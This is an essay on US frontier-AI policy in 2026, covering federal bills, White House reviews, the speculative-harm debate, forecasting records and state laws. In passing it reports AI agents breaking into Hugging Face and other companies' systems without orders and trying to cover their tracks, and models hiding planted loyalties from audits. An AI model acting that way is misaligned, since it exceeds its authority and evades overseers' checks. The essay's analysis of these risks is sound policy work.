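By December all three leading bills left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Any of the bills would still need Republican votes, and the SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor while the other two had none. A federal override of those state laws could easily come back as part of a compromise.

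### What does the White House require now?

The Trump administration had opposed state regulation of frontier AI and, Bullock recounts, had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. Its position changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. ArcaMax reports that in June, shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Fortune (2026) gives the order's title as "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security".

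The White House then moved towards firmer control without a statute, restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that same month. Over the following months it added the unpublished testing framework, the companies' "morally binding" commitments and the SI Force's 31 December deadline for hiring auditors. Yet in mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation.

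Congress has not passed a law that requires developers to get approval before a release. The reviews are voluntary, and the September commitments are only promises. The MONITOR Act would therefore do more than formalise the current approach, contrary to a passing remark by Hashim and colleagues.

The government can still create difficulties for a company that ignores its objections. After the June order, for example, Anthropic needed approval to restore access to Mythos 5. A developer whose new model alarmed officials would be reckless to assume it could go ahead without their agreement, but it does not follow that every frontier model needs permission.

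An informal system like this gives officials influence but gives the public little. Outsiders cannot tell what a developer has to prove, how long officials may take, or whether officials treat rival companies alike. If the developer and the White House agree to a release they should have stopped, nobody else is in a position to object.

The July FRONTIER Act would have added new powers but also limited this kind of pressure. It would have made the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could have challenged in court any order that bypassed the procedure. But officials who gave another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals, could probably still have used their existing powers.

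## Are the harms too speculative to legislate on?

These measures all address disasters that have not happened, and some critics think that is a poor basis for a law. They argued this forcefully in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047.

The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to publish and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they also would have needed the ability to shut down any model they directly controlled. Companies that supplied the computing power for training would have had duties too, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the work.

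Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. So did Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford researcher, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical threats to humanity's existence.

Governor Newsom gave different reasons for the veto. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power and ignored how people would use them. He argued that it would apply strict rules to an expensive model even for "the most basic functions" but exempt a cheaper, more dangerous one. Still, he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He first wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

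Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, replied in a California State Senate press release that Newsom was complaining "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He also rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical support. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom's message called for companies to adopt safety protocols, which was the bill's main requirement.

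Newsom's two complaints are compatible, since a rule based on cost can miss a dangerous small model and burden a harmless large one. But a better rule about which models to cover would address both. Only his demand for more evidence has much to do with whether the harms are too speculative.

People who call the harms speculative may mean any of three things:

- No AI model has ever caused a catastrophe.
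- Nobody can estimate the chance of one well enough to base a law on the number.
- AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to adapt.

Someone can believe one of these without believing the others, and they need different answers.

### No catastrophe has happened yet

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model caused mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident.

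However, OpenAI released ChatGPT only four years ago, and four years without a catastrophe is little evidence about the odds. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, there would be a 96% chance of seeing none in that time. Even if it were 50% a year, there would be a one in sixteen chance of seeing none. The models have also changed enormously. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects that a projection from past AI deaths would give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current technology, which is not what people are worried about.

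After the veto, Newsom asked Li and other experts to study the problem, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Li co-led despite having criticised SB 1047. The report points out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. They can do so because physicists have a good theory of how a bomb works, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a frontier model will do.

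Past false alarms are a better reason for scepticism. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. When the company released the model nine months later, it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

On the other hand, *Trust but Verify* describes risks that were once hypothetical as "serious, documented concerns". The evidence now looks like this:

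| Danger | Documented by December 2026 | Not documented |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | AI helps novices answer hard biology questions | A novice making a weapon with AI's help, or an attack |
| Cyberattacks | Models exploit unknown flaws, and state-linked attackers use AI tools | An AI-assisted attack that reaches the bills' thresholds |
| Loss of control | Agents break into another company's systems without orders | Agents that people cannot stop, or mass harm |
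| Seizure of power | Small experimental models hide a planted loyalty from some audits | A secret loyalty in a widely used model, or a coup |

The documented events show that the early steps are not science fiction, but nobody can work out from those events how likely the last steps are.

Some evidence of the kind Newsom had asked for arrived within nine months of his veto. By June 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. These were the companies' own judgements about what their models could do, not reports of harm.

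### Can anyone estimate the odds?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can put a useful number on the chance that AI causes human extinction. Their case doesn't rest on the lack of a past disaster.

They describe three ways to justify a probability. A car insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers. An astronomer combines the observed frequency of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a large one will hit. A forecaster with neither records nor a theory has to rely on judgement, and can only defend it by pointing to a good track record.

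For extinction caused by AI, judgement is all there is, and people's judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | A quarter of estimates were at or below | Median | A quarter were at or above |
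|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of them changed their minds. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites another study in which a sceptical group's estimate was 0.1% and a concerned group's was 25%, or 250 times higher.

A track record also can't show whom to trust about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it. The other does too, except that they report 1% for anything less likely than that, and so exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster misstates only 1% of them, and the usual scoring rules barely penalize the errors. With a floor of *ε* (here 0.01), the first forecaster's average advantage under the logarithmic rule is only about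 *ε*², or 0.0001. Each would have to make roughly 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, before that advantage could be distinguished from luck.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low. They think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, and that the state should not restrict it based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

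It is reasonable to ask someone who wants to ban AI research to prove their case. But a developer that releases a model also acts on a controversial belief, that the risk is small, and strangers bear the consequences if that belief is wrong. It is not obvious why the burden of proof should fall only on the regulator.

One reader of the essay replied that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Another reader noticed that forecasts of catastrophe don't clearly separate the danger from people's response to it. A superforecaster might give a low probability partly because she expects governments to act, so using her forecast as a reason for them not to act would be circular.

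Lohn's solution is to ask both how strongly the evidence supports an outcome and how likely it could be. He imagines a six-sided die on which you have seen one star and two blank faces, with three faces still hidden. One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so you might put the probability of rolling one at 1/3. But you have confirmed a star on only one of the six faces, so what he calls Belief is 1/6. As many as four faces could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show.

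He applies this to the concerned group's 25%. An expert who gives that number might have strong evidence that a catastrophe won't happen and somewhat weaker evidence that it will. Or she might have almost no evidence either way, and her Belief could be 0.1% and her Plausibility 99.7%. The first expert has given legislators something close to a real estimate, while the second has mainly given them a reason to pay for research.

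Most of the bills should also be judged against harms smaller than extinction, because their thresholds start at dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Computer worms have already done billions of dollars of damage without AI, and Lohn notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics. So Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against estimates for a loss of control but much weaker against estimates for cyberattacks.

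The objection that the harms are speculative is strongest against policies that depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. If the superforecasters' median of 0.38% were reliable, it would imply about 30 million expected deaths among eight billion people, which could justify almost any restriction. A law shouldn't rest on that calculation if its justification would fail were the true probability a thousand times lower. An inexpensive reporting requirement can be justified without it.

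### How good have forecasts of AI been?

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the previous 18 months of them with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd himself) | 94% by September 2026 |
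| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI can do software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability | The end of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| When AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
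| Effect on GDP and employment | Little so far (most forecasters) | Little so far |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies overestimated it only slightly.

Some forecasts were close or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were mostly close, with one clear exception, a cybersecurity test on which models beat the forecast by 20 percentage points. The famous scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised the figure to about 75%.

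None of these questions was about whether AI would hurt anyone. A model can become very good at mathematics without making an epidemic more likely, and faster progress could also bring better defences sooner. Todd also had a position to defend, since he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, though he reports his own misses along with everyone else's.

The record does, however, weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that anyone who wants to use extinction estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The superforecasters gave much lower estimates than the experts in 2022, but they have since been worse at predicting how fast AI improves. If they thought the danger was small partly because they expected slow progress, they now have a reason to raise their estimates, though nobody can say by how much.

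### Does slow adoption give society time?

The last row of Todd's table supports the third objection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

Their reason is that an invention does little until people build products with it and organisations change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let a car learn from its mistakes on public roads.

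Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness also protects people from dangerous AI, because nobody gives an untested system an important job. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. The essay therefore uses the word "speculative" for the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer never intended and does enormous harm. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is, as astronomers did when they established that the asteroid YR4 would not hit the Earth in 2032.

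The economic half of the argument has done well. The half about safety has two large gaps, and the two men have acknowledged both.

Misuse is one exception to the argument that AI will be adopted slowly. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) explains that the argument was about jobs and the economy. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI system, but a criminal can use one to attack the hospital the day it becomes available. The risk of misuse depends on whether the technology helps attackers more than defenders, so the argument's own authors reject it as a reason not to worry about terrorists or hackers.

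The other gap is that a model can be dangerous before anyone adopts it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and early warning signs had not led to a lasting shutdown. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI's hacking skills could improve.

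They maintain that other parts of their view have held up, in particular that trouble would come gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This is a fair reason to doubt stories in which a seemingly harmless model causes a catastrophe without warning. It is less reassuring about biology, where the first visible sign that a model had helped someone could be an outbreak.

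One of their predictions now looks somewhat doubtful. In 2025 they wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Matching the best humans would not refute the prediction, but a little more improvement might. Alexander adds that researchers still need to learn how well these systems do on less traditional questions, so they cannot yet make estimates of catastrophic risk reliable.

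Kapoor and Narayanan do not use "normal" to mean harmless, and they do not object to regulation as such. They think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies organise themselves. In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Bommasani, who had been a lead writer of the California report, announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They wrote that they expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They want society to concentrate on resilience, meaning its ability to withstand and recover from harm.

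### The evidence dilemma

Legislators who accept this uncertainty risk either acting too early or waiting too long, an "evidence dilemma" that SB 53 was meant to ease. The California report took the term from an early edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which warned that a sudden jump in AI's abilities could make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

To ease the dilemma, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that officials look beyond records of past harm to other evidence, including simulations, tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and the history of other industries. They also suggest passing laws that produce evidence.

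Cigarette companies suppressed independent research into the effects of their products, which delayed regulation and led to years of expensive lawsuits. The report uses this example to argue that when an industry holds most of the information about a danger, someone outside the industry needs to be able to check it. It does not accuse AI companies of suppressing research.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by the AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk, because some dangers are much harder to study than others. Such a standard can also block the research needed to meet it. If a legislature refuses to regulate until researchers show that a company's unreleased models behave dangerously, they may be unable to do so, because only the company has the models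 and no law requires it to give them access. The paper concludes that regulation should first aim to help people find and study the risks.

This uncertainty is the best argument for a disclosure law, because such a law is useful even if the danger turns out to be small. A company that has to report incidents creates a record that outsiders can learn from, provided officials publish enough of it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the advocates here. In their 2025 essay, they recommend transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as policies that would help however AI turns out. They would not agree that the same uncertainty justifies requiring a licence.

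A law meant to gather evidence has to let reassuring results loosen its rules, as well as letting alarming ones tighten them. Otherwise it is not really responding to evidence. For example, Hong and colleagues found that AI gave novices no clear advantage in finishing laboratory work, which was a reason to worry somewhat less about novices using the models tested. Legislators could make the law less one-sided by saying in advance which findings would tighten or loosen the rules.

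### Regulation is a gamble too

"Better safe than sorry" is a weak argument when both choices could do harm, and nobody can reliably estimate the lives lost to delay either.

Governments have made this kind of mistake before. American officials restricted the export of encryption software because they feared it would help criminals hide, and they opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials lifted most of the restrictions. Encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping, so a precaution that seemed sensible would have made ordinary people less safe if it had lasted.

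Kapoor and Narayanan fear a repeat with AI. In their 2026 essay on government intervention, they estimate that widely available models are only months behind the best ones. Restricting the best models would therefore gain little time, and a government determined to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to keep adding restrictions, first on open-weight models and eventually on research. Defenders would also lose access to these tools. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could be useful if it gives defenders a head start.

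They propose a higher standard of justification for measures with any of these features:

- The measure restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened.
- It burdens someone other than the person who would do the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making laws.

California's SB 53 raises little concern under this test, because it prohibits little and the legislature passed it in the usual way. The MONITOR Act raises more, because a developer would have to wait for approval even if its model had shown no sign of danger. The government's June 2026 order against Fable 5 arguably had all three features, since officials acted by letter, targeted a company rather than an attacker, and were responding to a possible danger.

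The second feature matters for terrorism but hardly at all for loss of control. When a developer's own AI agents break into another company, the developer is responsible, so a rule about how it contains them places the burden on the right party.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the effort on resilience. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, control access to dangerous materials, and pay experts to look for weaknesses in hospitals and power grids. They admit that this needs many agencies to cooperate, and that the American government is not very good at it. Spending on resilience is also speculative, because the attacks it is meant to prevent may never come. It is easier to justify, though, because screening DNA orders also helps to stop attackers who don't use AI.

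## Do these bills take attention from harms that are happening now?

Someone can think an AI catastrophe is quite likely and still oppose these bills because they believe the bills crowd out laws against harms that people already suffer. This complaint became prominent in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

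Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published a reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic Parrots" was their well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They objected that the letter worried about imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms from systems already in use. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists, and moderators who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering what models produce.

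*Nature* also ran an editorial that year urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that companies use the promise of human-level AI to set other concerns aside. In 2026 a critic in Tech Policy Press complained that the White House's policy framework offered nothing to people disadvantaged by biased systems in hiring, healthcare, housing and credit.

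The objection can hold even if catastrophe is possible. People who lose a job or are denied a loan because of an AI system seldom have lobbyists. Legislators can deal with only a few technology issues a year, and companies would rather discuss a disaster that may never come than pay for damage they have already done. A law that applies only above 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage could then let everyone feel that AI had been regulated while doing nothing for most of the people AI harms.

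### Does fear of catastrophe reduce other worries?

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

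Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. These were the effects of the existential headlines:

| Experiment | Participants | AI's rated capability to cause existential harm | Ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | Capability +0.18 on a 5-point scale |
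| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Not asked | Likelihood +0.36 and impact −0.42 on 10-point scales |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | Capability +0.12 on a 5-point scale; likelihood +0.07 and impact +0.11 on 10-point scales |

Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some would appear true by luck. Among the changes shown here, only the two increases in existential concern and the February increase of 0.18 remained statistically significant after this correction. The headlines made people more worried about extinction without consistently making them less worried about anything else. In the June experiment, participants in general considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely.

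The May experiment gives the objection some support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though after the correction the result just missed significance (P = 0.051). The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely, at least among Americans (half of the May sample was British).

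A bigger limitation is that the experiments measured concern, not lawmaking. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, but a committee chair has to choose which bills to take up. Reading five headlines once is also a poor approximation of following the news for several years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the finding counts against a simple version of the distraction theory but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

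### What Congress spent its time on

In Congress, the clearest case in 2026 of one agenda displacing the other was child safety displacing catastrophic risk, the opposite of what critics fear. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had scheduled a session on catastrophic-risk legislation before the August recess. According to Stan, he cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

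Child safety bills did move faster. In June, the House passed a package of online safety measures for children by a large majority (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*). On 5 August, a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee advanced four proposals that day, including the Act, which together covered addictive design and AI chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

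The Senate talks on catastrophic risk stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that there would be no committee action before the November election. Cruz told them the two parties had not agreed on a bill.

Cruz's explanation for the cancelled session is hard to reconcile with the idea that catastrophic risk was taking up the committee's time. His explanation may be incomplete, though, since a chair who has doubts about one bill can always find a more popular one to put first.

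Both agendas also ran into the same obstacles. The House went home in mid-September and did not plan to return until after the election (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). In the Senate, any member can stop a bill from passing without a formal vote. Cruz did this to an AI safety bill on 29 September, and the next day to a bill that would have let people sue over AI-generated imitations of their voice or likeness. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz called his own law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent the only major AI law of this Congress. That law, which President Trump signed in May 2025, addresses a present harm.

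### What the states passed

State legislatures pass far more AI laws than Congress, and very few of them concern frontier models. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 state AI laws by late November 2025. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 in the first half of 2026. The totals are not comparable, because Brennen uses different rules and puts the 2025 figure at 159, but the division by subject is clear enough:

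| Subject | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 65 laws | No total given |
| Companion chatbots | 2 laws | 14 laws |
| Broad protection against algorithmic discrimination | No new laws | Colorado greatly narrowed its 2024 law |
| Safety duties for frontier developers | 2 laws (California and New York) | 1 bill passed by legislators (Illinois) |

California, which passed a frontier law in 2025, continued the pattern by enacting more AI laws in September 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI evaluators and auditors, 13 on children's safety online, and 13 more on AI, including one that stops employers from leaving disciplinary and firing decisions to AI alone. He also vetoed several bills that unions wanted, including one to restrict the replacement of mental health workers with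 AI.

The number of laws passed is a poor measure of how much work each one took. A legislature can spend months fighting over one frontier-model bill, and may pass a deepfake bill in an afternoon. A long list of laws also doesn't mean that victims are well protected. MultiState found that 110 of the 136 laws from 2025 put no duties on private companies that build or use AI. Most of them penalised particular uses, such as making a sexual deepfake.

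The figures also show that "present harms" is too broad a category. Lawmakers have done fairly well at protecting children and victims of deepfakes, but badly at protecting people whom an algorithm unfairly rejects for a job or a flat. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, which is close to the harm that critics of catastrophic-risk bills complain about most.

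However, frontier bills probably did not cause that collapse. Anti-discrimination bills were already failing in 2025, when Virginia's governor vetoed the one that came closest to passing. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. The order listed child safety and data centres among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states. Brennen suggests that this helped steer legislators towards those subjects. If so, legislators turned away from discrimination mainly because of federal hostility and because other present harms were easier to legislate on.

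### What the thresholds leave out

The complaint about thresholds is correct almost by definition, because AI today mostly harms people one at a time and the bills cover only single incidents that cause harm on a very large scale.

Lowering the thresholds would have a limited effect, though, because the bills also restrict which kinds of harm count. Suppose that a program for screening job applications unfairly rejects 200,000 people, who lose an average of $10,000 each in wages. The FRONTIER Act would not help them even if its threshold were one death or $10,000, because their losses do not come from a single incident, lost wages are not property damage, and unfair screening is not one of the dangers that the bills list.

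Job applicants harmed by biased screening programs would need a law that covers the companies that build those programs and the employers that use them. A company can build a screening program with far less computation than a frontier model needs, and the employer decides how much to rely on it. Testing the program on past applications would reveal more about its bias than any test for biological weapons risks. Legislators therefore have good reason to write separate laws for frontier models and screening programs, and a narrow frontier law harms these applicants only if it takes the place of a law that would have helped them.

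### Do companies gain from the focus on catastrophe?

Companies have a motive to talk about catastrophic risk rather than current harms. Warning that a product could threaten humanity also advertises how powerful it is, while claims over past harm can be extremely expensive. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that its social networks had harmed children, although it denied the claims. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52 attorneys general joined the settlement.

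A motive alone doesn't show that companies benefit from talk of extinction. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), such talk would have to increase hype and investment, and the hype would then have to draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the link between extinction talk and investment: ChatGPT attracted investment, and the resulting rush to build AI made more people worry about extinction. It also points out that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

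The industry's lobbying also does not fit well with the theory that companies invented the danger of catastrophe to avoid regulation, because they would then be fighting rules that their own story had produced. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which was about catastrophes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the trade group NetChoice supported a June 2026 federal draft in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

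The critics can point to the "morally binding" commitments on frontier safety that AI executives signed at the White House in September. In that case the industry did help choose both the problem and the remedy. But several developers had already admitted that their models had broken into or probed other organisations' systems, so they could hardly have avoided the subject.

### Harms that accumulate

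Some researchers reject the choice between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe from an "accumulative" one. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when a very capable AI escapes control and overwhelms humanity. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

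*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that today's systems can make other existential risks worse. Suppose years of AI-generated falsehoods have led people to distrust health officials. An epidemic then kills many more people than it otherwise would have, even if AI had nothing to do with the disease.

If this is right, some laws against present harms also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the American bills miss part of the danger by requiring a single incident. The case is still mostly conceptual. The 2022 paper describes its analysis as a first step and calls for estimates of how likely each path is. Those estimates would be very hard to produce because the mechanism involves many causes over many years.

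Using the idea of existential risk factors to link present harms to catastrophic risk also has drawbacks. Almost any harm could weaken society a little, so calling them all existential risk factors doesn't help legislators decide what to do first. And if a biased program denies someone a mortgage, that person has a good complaint whether or not it has anything to do with the survival of humanity.

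### Working together

The two camps have moved closer since 2023. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate's leaders, as did the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter had provoked the "Stochastic Parrots" reply. In August, more than 50 public interest groups had urged Congress to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

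People worried about current harms and people worried about catastrophic risk could cooperate because both object to AI companies making these decisions on their own. Someone who distrusts the companies because of how they treat workers has little reason to trust them to keep their AI from helping people make biological weapons. Gebru and colleagues had endorsed the pause letter's statement that decisions about AI development "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and they wanted the law to hold companies responsible for what their products do.

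The September letter was still mostly about catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories called their demands on frontier models the minimum they would accept. Safety rules for children's chatbots appeared near the end, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". Consumer groups therefore gave more support to the frontier agenda than they received for their own.

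Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, went further in a framework she published on 7 October. Five of its six principles cover matters such as federal safety standards, continuous testing and international cooperation. The other combines protection for children, support for workers and human oversight of "consequential AI", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

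Cantwell's framework has no legislative text, and she was not part of Senate Majority Leader John Thune's negotiations. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who expected the framework might become more than one bill. Splitting it would be sensible drafting, but it would also let Congress pass one part and neglect the rest.

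### Trading away state protections

Efforts to address catastrophic risk and present harms conflict most directly when a federal catastrophic-risk law overrides state laws on other subjects. The three-year override in Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy AI, so most state rules on hiring, insurance and deepfakes would have stayed in force.

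Some others would not. Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office listed a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another law on marking AI-generated content. In 2023 Gebru and colleagues had asked that companies disclose their training data and that people know when they are looking at synthetic media. The bargain would have taken away, at least temporarily, protections these critics wanted, in return for protection against a danger they considered imaginary.

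The boundary between development and use is also unclear. One of California's new laws requires outside audits of companion chatbots for child safety. If a company had to retrain its model because of an audit, it could argue that the state was regulating development. A court might disagree, but the law could be in doubt for years.

Safety groups opposed the trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the override a "generational mistake" and ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the states had done far more for child safety and consumer protection than the draft would.

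Politicians who want to block state AI laws have tended to make exceptions for the most popular causes. In the summer of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year freeze on state AI laws that would have exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names and likenesses. Opponents objected that even the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and the deal collapsed (Axios, 2025). EPIC, a privacy group, found a similar gap in the White House's framework, which would exempt general consumer protection and child safety laws but does not mention state privacy laws or newer AI laws. Either proposal would have left a worker unfairly dismissed by an algorithm with less protection than a teenager or a singer.

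In early December 2026, Hashim and colleagues reported that none of the three leading federal bills would override stronger state laws, though an override could return in a compromise with Republicans. Shortly before Cantwell published her framework, Cruz said a federal standard would need to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". For a group that represents workers or tenants, whether a bill overrides state laws matters more than anything it requires of frontier developers. A broad override could remove protections their members already have, while a bill without one would take some of Congress's time away from their concerns.

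## Would the bills hand too much power to large companies or the state?

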